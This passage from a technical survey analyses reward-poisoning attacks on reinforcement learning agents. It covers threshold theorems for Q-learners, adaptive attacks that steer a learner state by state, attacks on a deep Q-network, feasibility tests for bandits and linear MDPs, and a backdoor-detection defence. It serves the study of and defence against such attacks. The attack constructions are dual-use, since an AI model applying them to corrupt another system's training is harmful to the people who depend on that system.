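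Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, cite the inception paper as evidence that rewards can look normal when a backdoor is active. They monitor the trained agent's action probabilities instead. For each action, they measure how far its probability is from its average in clean runs, relative to its usual variation, and combine these differences into a score. They set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from clean runs.

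Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor always shifts these probabilities, even when no trigger is present. The theorems for inception and Daze don't require such a shift, since a backdoored policy can match an optimal clean one exactly in every ordinary state. The defence therefore relies on imperfections in how neural networks learn backdoors. It also needs clean runs for comparison, which a victim with only a rigged simulator may be unable to get.

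## Threshold theorems: how large each change must be, and how fast it works

Zhang and colleagues let the attacker raise or lower any reward by at most Δ, instead of restricting false rewards to a set range. The victim is a Q-learner that usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but picks a random action with probability ε. The attacker knows the environment and sees the learner's whole Q-table before making each change.

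An attack counts as feasible here if the expected number of steps on which the Q-table doesn't favour the target policy is finite. A feasible attack may take a very long time, but the learner eventually adopts the target policy and keeps it.

### How far the estimates can move

Zhang and colleagues compare the victim with two imaginary learners that start with the same Q-table and follow the victim's path of states and actions. One always receives the true reward plus Δ, and the other the true reward minus Δ. All three use the usual Q-learning update, which moves an estimate a fraction α, the step size, of the way towards the value calculated from the latest step.

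A higher reward or a higher old estimate can never lower the result. If the victim's estimates lie between those of the other two before a step, they therefore still do afterwards. The imaginary learners' rewards follow fixed rules, so their estimates converge. An extra Δ at every step is worth Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ), so in the long run the victim's estimates satisfy

Q\*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ Q\*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ)

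whatever the attacker does. With γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.1, every estimate ends up within 1 of its true value.

The proof assumes that the learner keeps trying every action in every state and that its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. It doesn't assume that the learner's estimates converge, which an adaptive attacker could prevent. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, had already proved a bound of this form for fixed tables, where the estimates do converge.

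To make the learner prefer a target action, the attacker has to close the gap between its true value and that of the best action. The attacker can raise the first by at most Δ/(1 − γ) and lower the second by the same amount, which closes a gap of at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). An attack therefore fails if Δ is less than (1 − γ)/2 times the gap. This gives two thresholds:

Δ₁ = (1 − γ)/2 × the smallest gap, over all states, between the best and second-best actions

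Δ₂ = (1 − γ)/2 × the largest gap, over all states, between the best action and the best target action

Below Δ₁, the learner eventually finds the true optimal policy despite the attack. Below Δ₂, the attacker can't keep the target policy in place everywhere, but may still change what the learner does in some states.

For the farm robot, the gap is 0.8 at the depot and 3.8 in the field, so Δ₁ is 0.04. If the rival wants the robot to stay at the depot and also to return there from the field, Δ₂ is 0.19. With a cap of 0.1, the theorem rules out implanting the whole target policy but doesn't guarantee that the robot still behaves correctly at the depot.

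### The size at which a fixed table works

The upper threshold uses the same gap as Δ₂, with a plus sign in place of the minus sign:

Δ₃ = (1 + γ)/2 × the largest gap between the best action and the best target action

When Δ exceeds Δ₃, Zhang and colleagues can construct a fixed reward table that implants the target policy. They add Δ/(1 + γ) to the true value of every target action, subtract the same amount from every other action in the target states, and calculate the rewards that produce these values. The target action then has the highest value in its state, because its gain of 2Δ/(1 + γ) relative to the other actions is larger than any gap by which their true values exceeded its own.

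The false rewards also stay within the cap. Each one differs from the true reward by the change in Q(s, a) minus γ times the expected change in the next state's value. Neither change exceeds Δ/(1 + γ) in absolute value, so the false reward differs from the true one by at most (1 + γ) · Δ/(1 + γ) = Δ.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the largest gap is 1. Every attack fails if Δ is below 0.05, and an attack using a fixed table succeeds if Δ is above 0.95. Adapting to the learner can make an otherwise impossible attack possible only when Δ is between these values.

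The same factors, (1 − γ)/2 and (1 + γ)/2, appear in Ma and colleagues' bounds for recorded data. Zhang and colleagues extend the lower limit to an attacker who watches a live learner and adjusts every reward. In both cases, the two limits move apart as the learner gives more weight to future rewards. At γ = 0.99, the upper limit is 199 times the lower one.

### Between the thresholds

For fixed tables, the attacker can calculate exactly how large Δ must be. Huang and Zhu prove that a table of false rewards R′ installs the target policy if and only if every unwanted action a in every state s satisfies

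R′(s, a) < V†(s) − γ · E[V†(s′)]

where V† is the value of following the target policy under the false rewards. They state this for costs, with the inequality reversed. V† is a linear function of the rewards, so a standard solver can find the smallest cap under which some table meets all the conditions. Zhang and colleagues note that this cap is lower than Δ₃.

An attacker who can change rewards in only some states can also use the condition. Suppose the rival controls only the depot's rewards and wants the robot to come back from the field, where staying gives a reward of 2. The condition in the field becomes 2 < 0.1 × V†(field), and the rival meets it by raising the reward for staying at the depot above 2.22. Huang and Zhu identify environments in which such an attacker can always succeed, whatever the true costs are. Their test uses only the transition probabilities and the discount factor,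 but it doesn't limit how large the changes can be.

Ma and colleagues' two-state environment gives a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for moving, so the gap in each state is 1 at γ = 0.9. The attacker wants the agent always to move. The strongest poisoned reward table raises the reward for moving to Δ and cuts the reward for staying to 1 − Δ, so it works once Δ exceeds 0.5.

An adaptive attacker can't do better there. Suppose Δ = 0.4 and the learner eventually always prefers moving. The reward for moving is at most 0.4 per step, so the value V of either state can't remain above 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4. The reward for staying is at least 0.6 and the agent remains in the same state, so each time the agent stays, the update moves the estimate for staying towards at least 0.6 + 0.9V. This is more than V whenever V is below 6. The estimate for staying therefore keeps rising until it overtakes the estimate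 for moving, which contradicts the assumption.

The same kind of comparison gives exact thresholds in other small environments. One is Zhang and colleagues' main example, a chain of five states with the goal at the right end. Each move costs 0.1 and reaching the goal earns 1. The attacker wants the agent to move right as usual, except in the left-most state, where it should keep walking into the wall. Another is a single irreversible choice between earning 2 per step forever and earning 1 per step forever, where the attacker wants the agent to choose the lower reward. The published papers do not give these exact thresholds. The figures below assume γ = 0.9.

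| Environment and target | Largest gap | Δ₂: all attacks fail below | Exact threshold | Δ₃: a fixed table works above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One irreversible choice | 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 8.55 |
| Farm robot, never leave the depot | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| Two states, always move | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Five-state chain | 0.139 | 0.007 | 0.103 | 0.132 |

In all four rows, the exact threshold is the same for fixed and adaptive attacks. The first row shows that no theorem based only on γ and the gap can raise the lower limit, because a fixed attack succeeds just above it. In the other rows, the gap understates what the attacker has to overcome. It measures the loss from taking the target action once and acting optimally afterwards, but the attacker wants the agent to take that action repeatedly.

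Adaptation probably doesn't lower the threshold for any target policy that specifies one action in every state. Once the learner has adopted such a policy for good, the maximum in its update is always the target action's value, so its estimates depend linearly on the rewards. If the step sizes also shrink, false rewards that vary over time have the same average effect as a fixed table of their averages. That table stays within the same cap and keeps the target actions' values at least as high as those of the other actions. Zhang and colleagues don't make this argument, and it doesn't cover every partial target, because the best action can keep changing in a state where the attacker has no preference.

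Later work has not narrowed the general interval. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues again derive Δ₃ only as a sufficient condition. They state that when Δ is above Δ₃, the target action can lead by 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ), the same lead as in the 2020 construction. That construction raises the rewards for target actions, whereas their own test for limits on total cost leaves those rewards unchanged. Under that restriction, Δ₃ isn't always enough. In the two-state environment, the reward for moving would stay at 0, so the attacker would have to cut the reward for staying by more than 1, although Δ₃ is 0.95.

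### How long a fixed table takes

A feasible attack can still be too slow to be practical. With a fixed table of false rewards, the learner discovers those rewards by trying actions, and it may reach some states only through random exploration. Zhang and colleagues show that the expected number of steps on which the learner lacks the target policy is at most a multiple of L⁵, where L is the covering number, a bound on how long the learner takes to try every action in every state. For a learner that explores by occasionally taking random actions, L can grow exponentially with the number of states.

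An exponential upper bound doesn't prove that an attack is slow, because the attack might succeed long before the bound. The chain example gives a reason to expect a slow attack. The agent starts beside the goal, and the target policy sends it right, towards the goal, from every state but the last. It therefore reaches the left-most state only through a run of random moves to the left, each of which has a 5% chance when ε = 0.1 and there are two actions.

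From the start, the agent needs 20 steps on average to get one state further left. From the next state it again needs 20 tries on average, but 19 of them take it right, and each of those costs another 20 steps to undo. The total is 20 + 19 × 20 = 400 steps. The next state takes 20 + 19 × 400 = 7,620. Adding these up gives the expected time to reach the left-most state:

| States, not counting the goal | Steps to reach the left-most state |
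|---|---|
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 420 |
| 4 | 8,040 |
| 5 | 152,840 |

Each extra state multiplies the time by about 19. These figures come from a recursion in Zhang and colleagues' appendix. Their printed solution to the recursion grows at the right rate but has the wrong constant, so it gives about 1 step for the first row.

The calculation assumes that the learner already prefers to move right while it still needs to explore the left-hand end. A learner whose initial estimates are higher than anything it later experiences would try untested actions sooner. The chain therefore shows that a fixed table can take exponentially long, but not that every fixed table must do so against every Q-learner.

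### Steering the learner to one state at a time

In Zhang and colleagues' fast adaptive attack, an attacker who can see the Q-table uses false rewards to lead the agent to a target state, teaches it the target action there, and then leads it to the next one. The attacker therefore doesn't have to wait for random exploration to bring the agent to each target state.

At each step the attacker steers the agent toward a temporary policy. This policy takes the target action in the current target state and in those already dealt with, and everywhere else it takes the quickest route to the current target state. If the agent takes the temporary policy's action, the attacker adds just enough reward to make that action the highest-valued one after the update. If the agent takes any other action, the attacker subtracts enough reward to bring its value below that of the policy's action. If the agent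 never acted at random, each state would need at most A − 1 visits, where A is the number of actions.

The attacker starts with the target states furthest from the agent's starting point. In the chain, the attacker first teaches the agent to walk into the wall at the left-hand end, then to move right in the other states. If the order were reversed, the agent would already have learned to turn back before it reached the end.

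For k target states, Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected number of steps without the target policy is at most

k · |S| · |A| · H/(1 − ε) + |A|/(1 − ε) · (|A|/ε)ᵏ · D

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the maximum length of an episode. D is the longest time the agent needs to get from one state to another by the best route, including its random moves. In grid worlds, D is at most proportional to |S|². If H grows no faster than |S|, the whole bound is then polynomial in the number of states, provided that k is small.

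The number of target states, k, appears as an exponent. With two actions and ε = 0.1, each additional target state multiplies the second term by 20. The bound is polynomial only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of |S|. It becomes infinite as ε approaches 0 because the proof allows for any order of target states, including orders in which the actions already taught block the way to the next state. An agent that never acts at random would then never reach that state.

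The attacker also needs a larger Δ, because the guarantee holds only if the cap never limits the changes the attack requires. Zhang and colleagues call the necessary size Δ₄. They have no formula for it and find it by simulation. To raise an estimate by an extra 1 in a single update, the attacker must add 1/α to the reward, where α is the learner's step size. This is about 1.1 at their step size of 0.9, but 100 at 0.01. Against a learner that updates slowly, the attacker would have to make much larger changes or spread them over many visits.

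How fast a teacher can work also depends on what they control besides the rewards. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2020) determines the smallest number of samples needed to teach a Q-learner through rewards, for teachers with different degrees of control over the environment, and gives teaching algorithms that reach these minimums.

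### Planning the best adaptive attack

The fast attack may not be the best one, and finding the best one is itself a reinforcement learning problem with the attacker as the agent. Zhang and colleagues define an MDP in which each state combines the victim's current step with its entire Q-table, and each action is a reward change between −Δ and Δ. The attacker's loss adds up, over the target states, how far the highest Q-value of any unwanted action exceeds that of any target action, plus a small margin. This gives the attacker more guidance than a loss that only records whether the whole target policy is in place.

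*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general construction, in which the attacker can alter the state and the victim's observation, action and reward. The construction divides each step into four moments, one for each kind of change. The attacker's state records what has happened so far within the step, so the best choice at each moment depends only on that state. If there are finitely many possible rewards, the attacker can compute an optimal attack in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the victim's policy.

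That efficiency result concerns a victim with a fixed policy, whose behaviour can't be changed by false rewards alone. McMahan and colleagues extend the construction to victims that respond to a limited amount of past history. The computing time then depends on the size of a list of the victim's action probabilities for every possible history, which grows exponentially with the length of the history. A Q-learner's estimates depend on everything since training began, so the result doesn't give an efficient way to plan attacks on a learner.

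Zhang and colleagues keep the Q-table in the attacker's state instead, which avoids listing histories but leaves infinitely many possible states. They use TD3, a deep reinforcement learning method for continuous actions, to search for a good attack. Each search uses 5,000 simulated episodes of 1,000 steps, so the attacker needs a copy of the victim and its environment to practise on.

### Experiments on chains and grids

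In all the tabular experiments, Zhang and colleagues attack a Q-learner with initial estimates of 0, a step size of 0.9, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. On the five-state chain they ran each attack 1,000 times and counted the steps, out of 100,000, on which the Q-table didn't favour the target policy. They report these averages:

| Attack on the five-state chain | Δ | Steps without the target policy |
|---|---|---|
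| Fixed table from the Δ₃ theorem | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Fast adaptive attack | 1 | 30.4 |
| Fast adaptive attack, improved by TD3 | 1 | 13 |

The first figure is close to the 8,040 steps that the recursion gives for a chain with four states besides the goal, which suggests that most of the time was spent waiting for the agent to wander left. The adaptive attacks' larger cap doesn't account for most of the difference. When Zhang and colleagues used TD3 to search for the best fixed rule at caps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, its cost stayed high and fell only slightly as the cap grew.

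At a cap of 0.1, the adaptive attacks were no better than the fixed ones. Every attack's cost was still far below 100,000 steps, even though the cap is below Δ₃ (0.132). Zhang and colleagues conclude that all the attacks were feasible and that the thresholds are not tight. The thresholds are loose, but 0.1 is also just below the exact threshold of 0.103, so by that calculation no attack with this cap can keep the target policy in place forever. The experiment could easily fail to show this, because an agent that follows the target policy returns to the left-most state only once in several thousand steps and so has few chances to correct its estimates there.

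Zhang and colleagues measured the attack cost on chains of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states, with each reward change capped at 2. The cost of the best fixed rule they found grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain, while the cost of both adaptive attacks grew linearly. The target policy specifies an action in every state, so the number of target states grows with the chain and the polynomial guarantee doesn't apply. The adaptive attack's cost was much lower than its bound, and the researchers suggest that the bound could be improved.

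They then compared three adaptive attacks on chains of 6 and 12 states and on a 10 × 10 grid with two different partial targets, running each attack 20 times. TD3 on its own never installed all the target actions. It succeeded only in states that the victim visited often, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its random trial changes rarely led the victim to the other states. The hand-designed attack installed the target policies and gave TD3 a much better starting point.

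How much TD3 improved the hand-designed attack depended on the layout of the target states. In the first grid target, the target actions led the agent along a line of target states, beginning with the one furthest from the start. The hand-designed attack also begins at the furthest state, so it was already efficient and TD3 had little to improve. In the second target, the furthest state was in the middle of the line, and TD3 cut the attack from about 1,000 steps to about 500.

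### A test on a deep Q-network

Zhang and colleagues also attacked a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the Q-table with a neural network. The task was CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and receives a reward of 1 per step, for up to 200 steps. The DQN could already balance the pole for all 200 steps when the attack began. The attacker had no particular target policy and wanted the DQN to perform as badly as possible.

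They froze all but the last layer of the network to keep the attacker's problem manageable, and trained the attack with TD3. The DQN's performance deteriorated much faster under this attack than when they subtracted 1.1 from every reward.

This comparison only weakly tests fixed rewards in general. Subtracting 1.1 turns each reward of 1 into −0.1, so the agent eventually does better by letting the pole fall and ending the episode. But every action gets the same −0.1, whereas a table of fixed rewards could directly penalise the action that keeps the pole up in each state. The experiment shows that an attacker can plan against part of a neural network's internal state, though only on a small task with most of the network frozen.

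### Large action gaps as a defence

Because Δ₁ and Δ₂ are proportional to the gaps between action values, Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best actions are much better than the others. This gives little protection to learners that look far ahead. To guarantee that changes of up to 0.1 have no lasting effect, every gap must be at least 2 at γ = 0.9 and at least 20 at γ = 0.99.

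A designer has few ways to widen the gaps between action values. Multiplying every reward by 10 widens them tenfold, but often lets the attacker make changes ten times larger too. For example, someone who posts fake ratings can move a rating from one end of the scale to the other, whatever reward numbers the designer assigns to the ratings. Potential-based shaping shifts all the action values in a state equally, so the gaps stay the same. Extra rewards for the best actions would widen the gaps, but the designer would have to know in advance which actions are best.

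If the true rewards span a range of width W, two action values can differ by at most W/(1 − γ), so neither Δ₁ nor Δ₂ can exceed W/2. Therefore, no choice of gaps can give a guarantee against an attacker who can replace the lowest reward with the highest, a change of W.

The thresholds may be more useful for measuring vulnerability than for reducing it. *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes that a learner use the region in which attacks must fail to evaluate its own robustness. Δ₁ is a poor measure for this, because a single state with two almost equally good actions brings it close to 0, even if confusing them would do no harm. Δ₂ is more informative, but Huang and Zhu note that the learner must know which policy the attacker wants. The calculation also requires the true action values, which a learner trained on suspect rewards doesn't have. A developer with a trusted simulator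 could compute these values before training and check the few target policies that would do the most damage.

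## A computable test: which environments resist a limited total budget

Zhang and colleagues study attacks with a cap on each reward change but no limit on the total. A seller who buys fake reviews may care more about how long they must keep buying them than about how extreme each one is. A limited total budget is stricter because it requires the sum of the changes, measured by their size, to be sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than training time. If the sum grows as √T, where T is the number of training steps, it reaches 1,000 after a million steps and 10,000 after a hundred million, so the average change per step falls from 0.001 to 0.0001.

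A lasting bonus for the target action would exceed a limited total budget, because a learner that follows the target policy collects it at almost every step. The attacker therefore has to leave the target policy's rewards true, apart from brief or fading changes, and make the alternatives worse. This restriction applies only in states that the target policy visits. The farm robot's rival can still cut the field's reward using little of the total budget, because the robot soon stops going there.

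If the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, and rewards can go as low as the attacker likes, the attacker can always implant the chosen policy by penalizing other actions heavily enough. An environment can resist only if something limits how far the attacker can lower the estimated values of those actions. The features the learner uses to describe its actions or a limited range of rewards can impose such a limit.

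### An action that no linear reward can rank first

Many learners describe each action with a list of numbers, called features, and model its expected reward as a weighted sum of them. They estimate the weights, so a false reward for one action also changes the estimated rewards of others.

Suppose the robot sows a field with wheat, barley or half of each. The features are the two crops' shares of the field, so wheat is (1, 0), barley is (0, 1) and the mixture is (½, ½). Wheat earns 3 and barley earns 1, so the mixture earns 2. An attacker who wants the robot to sow the mixture can try to mislead it about the weights of wheat and barley, p and q. The robot would then value the mixture at (p + q)/2, which can't exceed the larger of p and q, so the attacker can at best make the mixture tie with the single crops.

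LinUCB, a standard learner for such problems, never sows the mixture. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimated reward and chooses the action with the highest total. The mixture's estimate is exactly the average of the two pure crops' estimates, and the formula for the bonus makes the mixture's bonus smaller than the average of theirs. At least one pure crop therefore has a higher total at every step, however much the attacker alters the rewards.

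Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, give a general test for environments of this kind, which have a single state and linear rewards. In their main example, the two rivals' features average to twice the target's. The true weights are (1, 1). Keeping the target's reward at 1 fixes the second weight, so the attacker can choose only the first, α:

| Action | Features | True reward | Reward the attacker can create |
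|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Rival A | (1, 2) | 3 | 2 + α |
| Rival B | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 − α |

The rivals' rewards always average 2, so at least one of them beats the target. Without rival B, the attacker could choose α = −2 and reduce rival A's reward to 0.

An attacker with no limit on the total can install this target, unlike the mixture. With weights of (0, −0.1), the target earns −0.1 and both rivals earn −0.2. This puts the target first, but the attacker has to lower its reward by 1.1 at almost every step. The true rewards matter as well as the features. If the target's true reward were −1, the rivals' rewards would average −2, and the attacker could put the target first without changing its reward.

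Wang and colleagues turn this into a test by computing ε\*, the largest lead the target can have over its best alternative under any weights that keep the target's reward at its true value. According to their theorem, an attack with a sublinear total budget exists exactly when ε\* is positive.

They conclude that ordinary bandits, in which each action has its own feature, are always open to attack. Their proof lowers the other actions' rewards as far as necessary, but the test limits the weight vector's length to 1. Under that limit, an attacker cannot make a target action look best if its true reward is below −1/√k, where k is the number of actions. The conclusion therefore holds only if the attacker can lower rewards freely.

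### The program for environments with many states

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the test to linear MDPs with episodes of H steps and no discounting. Each state and action has a feature vector φ(s, a) with d entries and a length of at most 1. At step h, the expected reward and the probability of the next state are

r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θₕ

P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) P₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a) P_d(s′)

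Here θₕ is a vector of reward weights, and P₁ to P_d are fixed probability distributions over next states. These distributions can differ from step to step. Because the features determine both the reward and the probability of each next state, every action value is also a weighted sum of features. An ordinary table of states and actions is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair.

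The attacker chooses false reward weights θ†₁, …, θ†_H to make the lead ε as large as possible, subject to these constraints:

- **Lead:** Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε, for every other action a
- **No lasting cost:** φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ
- **Size:** the length of θ†ₕ is at most √d

Q† is the action value under the false rewards. The constraints on lead and lasting cost apply at each step to every state the target policy can reach at that step. The size constraint places the same limit on the false weights as the model places on the true ones.

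The target policy's value is a sum of rewards over the remaining steps, so Q† depends linearly on the false weights. Only the size constraint is quadratic, so the problem is a convex quadratic program. When there are finitely many states and actions, a standard solver can find the largest possible lead, ε\*. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the attacker can install π† with a sublinear total budget if and only if ε\* is positive.

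The program uses the true rewards only for the target policy's own actions. An attacker who knows how the environment moves between states doesn't need to know the true rewards for other actions, because the false rewards replace them.

Unless the size constraint limits the attacker, a linear MDP can resist only through alternatives to the target policy that keep the agent among the states that policy visits. The probability that an action leads to any other state is a weighted sum of features, and it is zero for every action the target policy takes in the states it visits. The attacker can therefore penalize leaving those states by subtracting a large multiple of this probability from all rewards, without changing the rewards the target policy earns. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues don't make this argument, but it follows from their definition.

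An attacker may accept any of several policies. If those policies all visit the same states, the attacker can use one extended program to look for the easiest to install. Otherwise, the attacker has to test each policy separately.

### Why the sign of ε\* matters

When ε\* is positive, the solution gives the attacker a fixed table of replacement rewards, φ(s, a) · θ†ₕ. The attacker leaves the reward alone when the learner follows the target policy π† and otherwise replaces it with the value from the table. Because of the constraint on lasting cost, all the rewards the learner receives fit one linear environment, in which π† is best.

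Each departure from π† then lowers the learner's expected reward by at least ε\*, so a learner with total regret R can depart at most about R/ε\* times. With a regret of 1,000 over a million episodes and ε\* = 0.1, the limit is about 10,000 departures, or 1% of episodes. The attacker uses a bounded amount of its budget on each departure, so the total budget it needs grows sublinearly whenever the regret does. Halving ε\* doubles the upper bound on that total.

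For a negative ε\*, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues argue by contradiction, using a learner called LSVI-UCB. This learner estimates action values by linear regression, working backwards from the last step of an episode, and adds an uncertainty bonus as LinUCB does. Suppose an attack with a sublinear total budget makes it follow π† in almost every episode. It then receives so many true rewards for the target actions that the false ones hardly affect their average, and its estimates for those actions approach the true values.

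The attacker can still distort the part of the estimated weights that has no effect on target actions. But whenever the learner chooses a target action, that action's estimate plus its bonus must be at least as high as any alternative's. The target actions' bonuses shrink towards zero, so in the limit the learner's estimates form a solution of the program with a lead of at least 0, and no such solution exists if ε\* is negative.

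This argument holds even if the attacker uses the learner's entire history to choose each false reward, so adapting to the learner can't make an attack succeed when ε\* is negative. When ε\* is positive, a fixed table is enough. For an attacker who knows the environment and has a limited total budget, dynamic rewards can therefore make a difference only when ε\* is exactly 0.

### Limits of the theorem

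An environment counts as attackable if an attack exists against every learner with sublinear regret. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore need to find only one such learner that resists to show that an environment is not attackable. They call environments that are not attackable "intrinsically robust", but the term overstates the theorem's guarantee, because other learners with sublinear regret may still be vulnerable in them.

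Resistance to the attack depends on both the environment and the learner's assumptions. In the sowing example, LinUCB resists because it can't represent rewards in which a mixture is better than both of its ingredients. A learner that ignores the features and keeps a separate average for each action also has sublinear regret, but it doesn't resist. The attacker can teach it to choose the mixture within a limited total budget by reporting 1 for wheat and 1 for barley and leaving the mixture at its true 2.

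The proof also uses a modified learner. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe LSVI-UCB as a standard algorithm, but their appendix replaces its constant regularisation term, which pulls the estimated weights towards zero, with one that grows as √t. They need this to keep the weights within the program's size constraint. The modified learner still has sublinear regret, but their regret bound grows as T^(3/4), compared with √T for the original.

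When ε\* is exactly 0, their argument covers only attackers whose false rewards, like the program's, never change what the target policy earns. It leaves out other attacks that work. Suppose the true weights in Wang and colleagues' example are instead (1, 0), so that the target earns 0 and the rivals earn 1 and −1. An attacker who keeps the target's reward at 0 can at best create a three-way tie, so ε\* = 0.

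If the attacker uses weights of (0, −δ), the target's reward becomes −δ and both rivals' rewards become −2δ. With δ = T^(−1/4), the changes to the target's reward total at most T^(3/4). A learner whose regret grows as √T chooses the rivals at most about T^(3/4) times, so the changes to their rewards also have a sublinear total. Over a million steps, δ is about 0.03 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000. The attack succeeds with a fixed table, even though the theorem by Wang and colleagues classes every environment with ε\* = 0 as safe. The sowing example also has ε\* = 0, but there LinUCB resists whatever the attacker's budget, so ε\* = 0 alone doesn't determine whether an environment resists attack.

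Environments close to the boundary are also a practical problem, because a developer usually has to estimate the program's inputs. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues generated linear MDPs with 20 states, 5 actions, 10 features and 10 steps per episode, then added random noise to the reward weights. With a noise level of 0.2, the program correctly classified 98% of clearly vulnerable environments and 100% of clearly resistant ones, but only 60% of those with ε\* between −0.1 and 0.1.

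Even small amounts of noise in the features often changed whether an environment tested as vulnerable or resistant. The choice of features can matter as much as the task. In tests on simulated robots, the same task was vulnerable with some learned features and resistant with others.

### Resistance from a limited reward range

A limited reward range can protect an environment even when the learner uses an ordinary table. In a two-step example by Rangi and colleagues, staying earns 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, while moving earns 1. An attacker who wants the agent always to stay falls short by 0.1.

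Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give ε\* = −0.1 for this example. That figure requires rewards between 0 and 1, which the program as printed doesn't enforce. With only the size constraint, the attacker could assign a reward of about −1.76 to moving from state 1, and ε\* would be about 1.66.

The figure also holds only if some episodes start in state 2. If every episode starts in state 1, an obedient agent never visits state 2, so the attacker can cut its reward for staying from 0.6 to 0 using little of the total budget, and the attack succeeds within the range. Rangi and colleagues rule out this attack by requiring the target action's reward to stay true in every state, which is stricter than limiting the total budget.

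If episodes start in both states, the attacker can still install the policy by corrupting rewards indefinitely. A reward table that gives 1 for staying and 0 for moving in both states keeps every reward in range. With half the episodes starting in each state, it uses an average of 1.15 units of budget per episode, or 1.15 million over a million episodes. Another table uses less by setting the reward for moving to 0 and raising the reward for staying in state 1 to just over 0.3. It uses about 50,000 units over a million episodes and 500,000 over ten million. The environment resists only attacks whose average budget use per episode falls towards zero, so a reward table can still install any policy in it.

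The combined attack by Rangi and colleagues, which changes actions as well as rewards, avoids this continuing corruption because the attacker intervenes only when the agent tries to move. Their upper bound on total corruption is proportional to √T divided by the smallest true reward for any target action. The attacker reports a reward of 0 for every other action, so a target action leads the others only by its true reward. In the two-state example the smallest such reward is 0.25, so the bound is four times what it would be if staying earned 1. If a target action earned almost nothing, the attack could require a very large budget.

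An attacker whose total changes, C, grow more slowly than √T can't succeed against every learner. Rangi and colleagues point to BARBAR-RL, a robust algorithm whose regret grows as √T + C². If C grows more slowly than √T, then C² grows more slowly than T. The regret therefore does too, and the algorithm still learns its true task.

### Attacking an unknown environment

The program needs the transition probabilities and the target policy's true rewards. An attacker who doesn't know these at the start can learn them during training, because the attacker sees each true reward before replacing it.

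If there is no limit on how low rewards can go, the attacker can make up for missing knowledge with larger penalties. Rangi and colleagues keep a range of plausible values for each average reward and narrow it as data come in. When the learner takes an unwanted action at step h, they replace its reward with

(lowest plausible reward for the target action) − ε − (H − h) × (highest plausible reward − lowest plausible reward)

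The last bracket is the difference between the highest and lowest plausible rewards over all states and actions, which is the most the learner could gain per remaining step by reaching a better state. In the two-state example with ε = 0.1, once the estimates are accurate, the false reward for moving from state 1 at the first step is 0.25 − 0.1 − (1 − 0.25) = −0.6. Moving and then staying earns 0, compared with 0.5 for staying twice. The total cost still grows roughly as √T, even though the attacker never has to learn where actions lead.

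Rakhsha and colleagues consider an attacker who faces a sequence of L learners, each training for T steps in the same environment. The attacker knows neither the environment nor the learners' algorithms, only that each learner makes a sublinear number of poor choices. For the first few learners, the attacker replaces every reward with 0 or 1, decided by a coin flip. All actions then look equally good on average, and a learner that must do well in any environment can't rule out an action it has hardly tried. These learners therefore explore everything, and the attacker records the true rewards and transitions.

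The attacker works out a set of environments that fit the records, then finds penalties that would install π† in all of them while leaving the target actions' rewards unchanged. It applies these penalties to later learners from a fixed table. Rangi and colleagues calculate that the total corruption grows roughly as T log L + L√T. The first term comes from the exploration and is proportional to T, so the attack takes a lot of corruption against a single learner. The total averages less than 0.01 per step over 1,000 learners with a million steps each, ignoring constants.

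A single learner with linear rewards requires a different approach. Wang and colleagues attack LinUCB in two stages. During the first T₁ steps, the attacker supplies rewards from an invented environment in which the target action is best. The learner soon chooses that action most of the time, which gives the attacker many observations of its true reward, the only true reward the test needs. The attacker then calculates ε\* and, if it is positive, uses the second stage to lower the other actions' rewards while leaving the target's unchanged.

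The learner still has the invented rewards in its data, so the attacker cancels those for the target action with one large correction. If those rewards were 0.5 too high on 1,000 steps, the correction is about −500. This works because the learner's regression depends on the sum of the rewards, but a simple range check would catch the correction. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a learner could notice the change in rewards between the stages.

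Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total cost is at most

T₁ + √(T · T₁) + T/√T₁

The first term is the corruption needed for the invented rewards. The second arises because those rewards distort the learner's later estimates, so it returns to the rivals more often. The third comes from the attacker's error in estimating the target's reward, which shrinks as 1/√T₁ but affects all the remaining steps. The best choice is T₁ = √T, which makes the total corruption of order T^(3/4). Over a million steps, that is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

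The attack's total corruption rises to T^(4/5), or about 63,000 over a million steps, against Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm designed to tolerate some corruption. In simulations with 30 actions and 10,000 steps, the two-stage attack made both learners choose the target most of the time. Wang and colleagues simulated only environments that their test had classed as attackable, so the results don't show whether the others resist.

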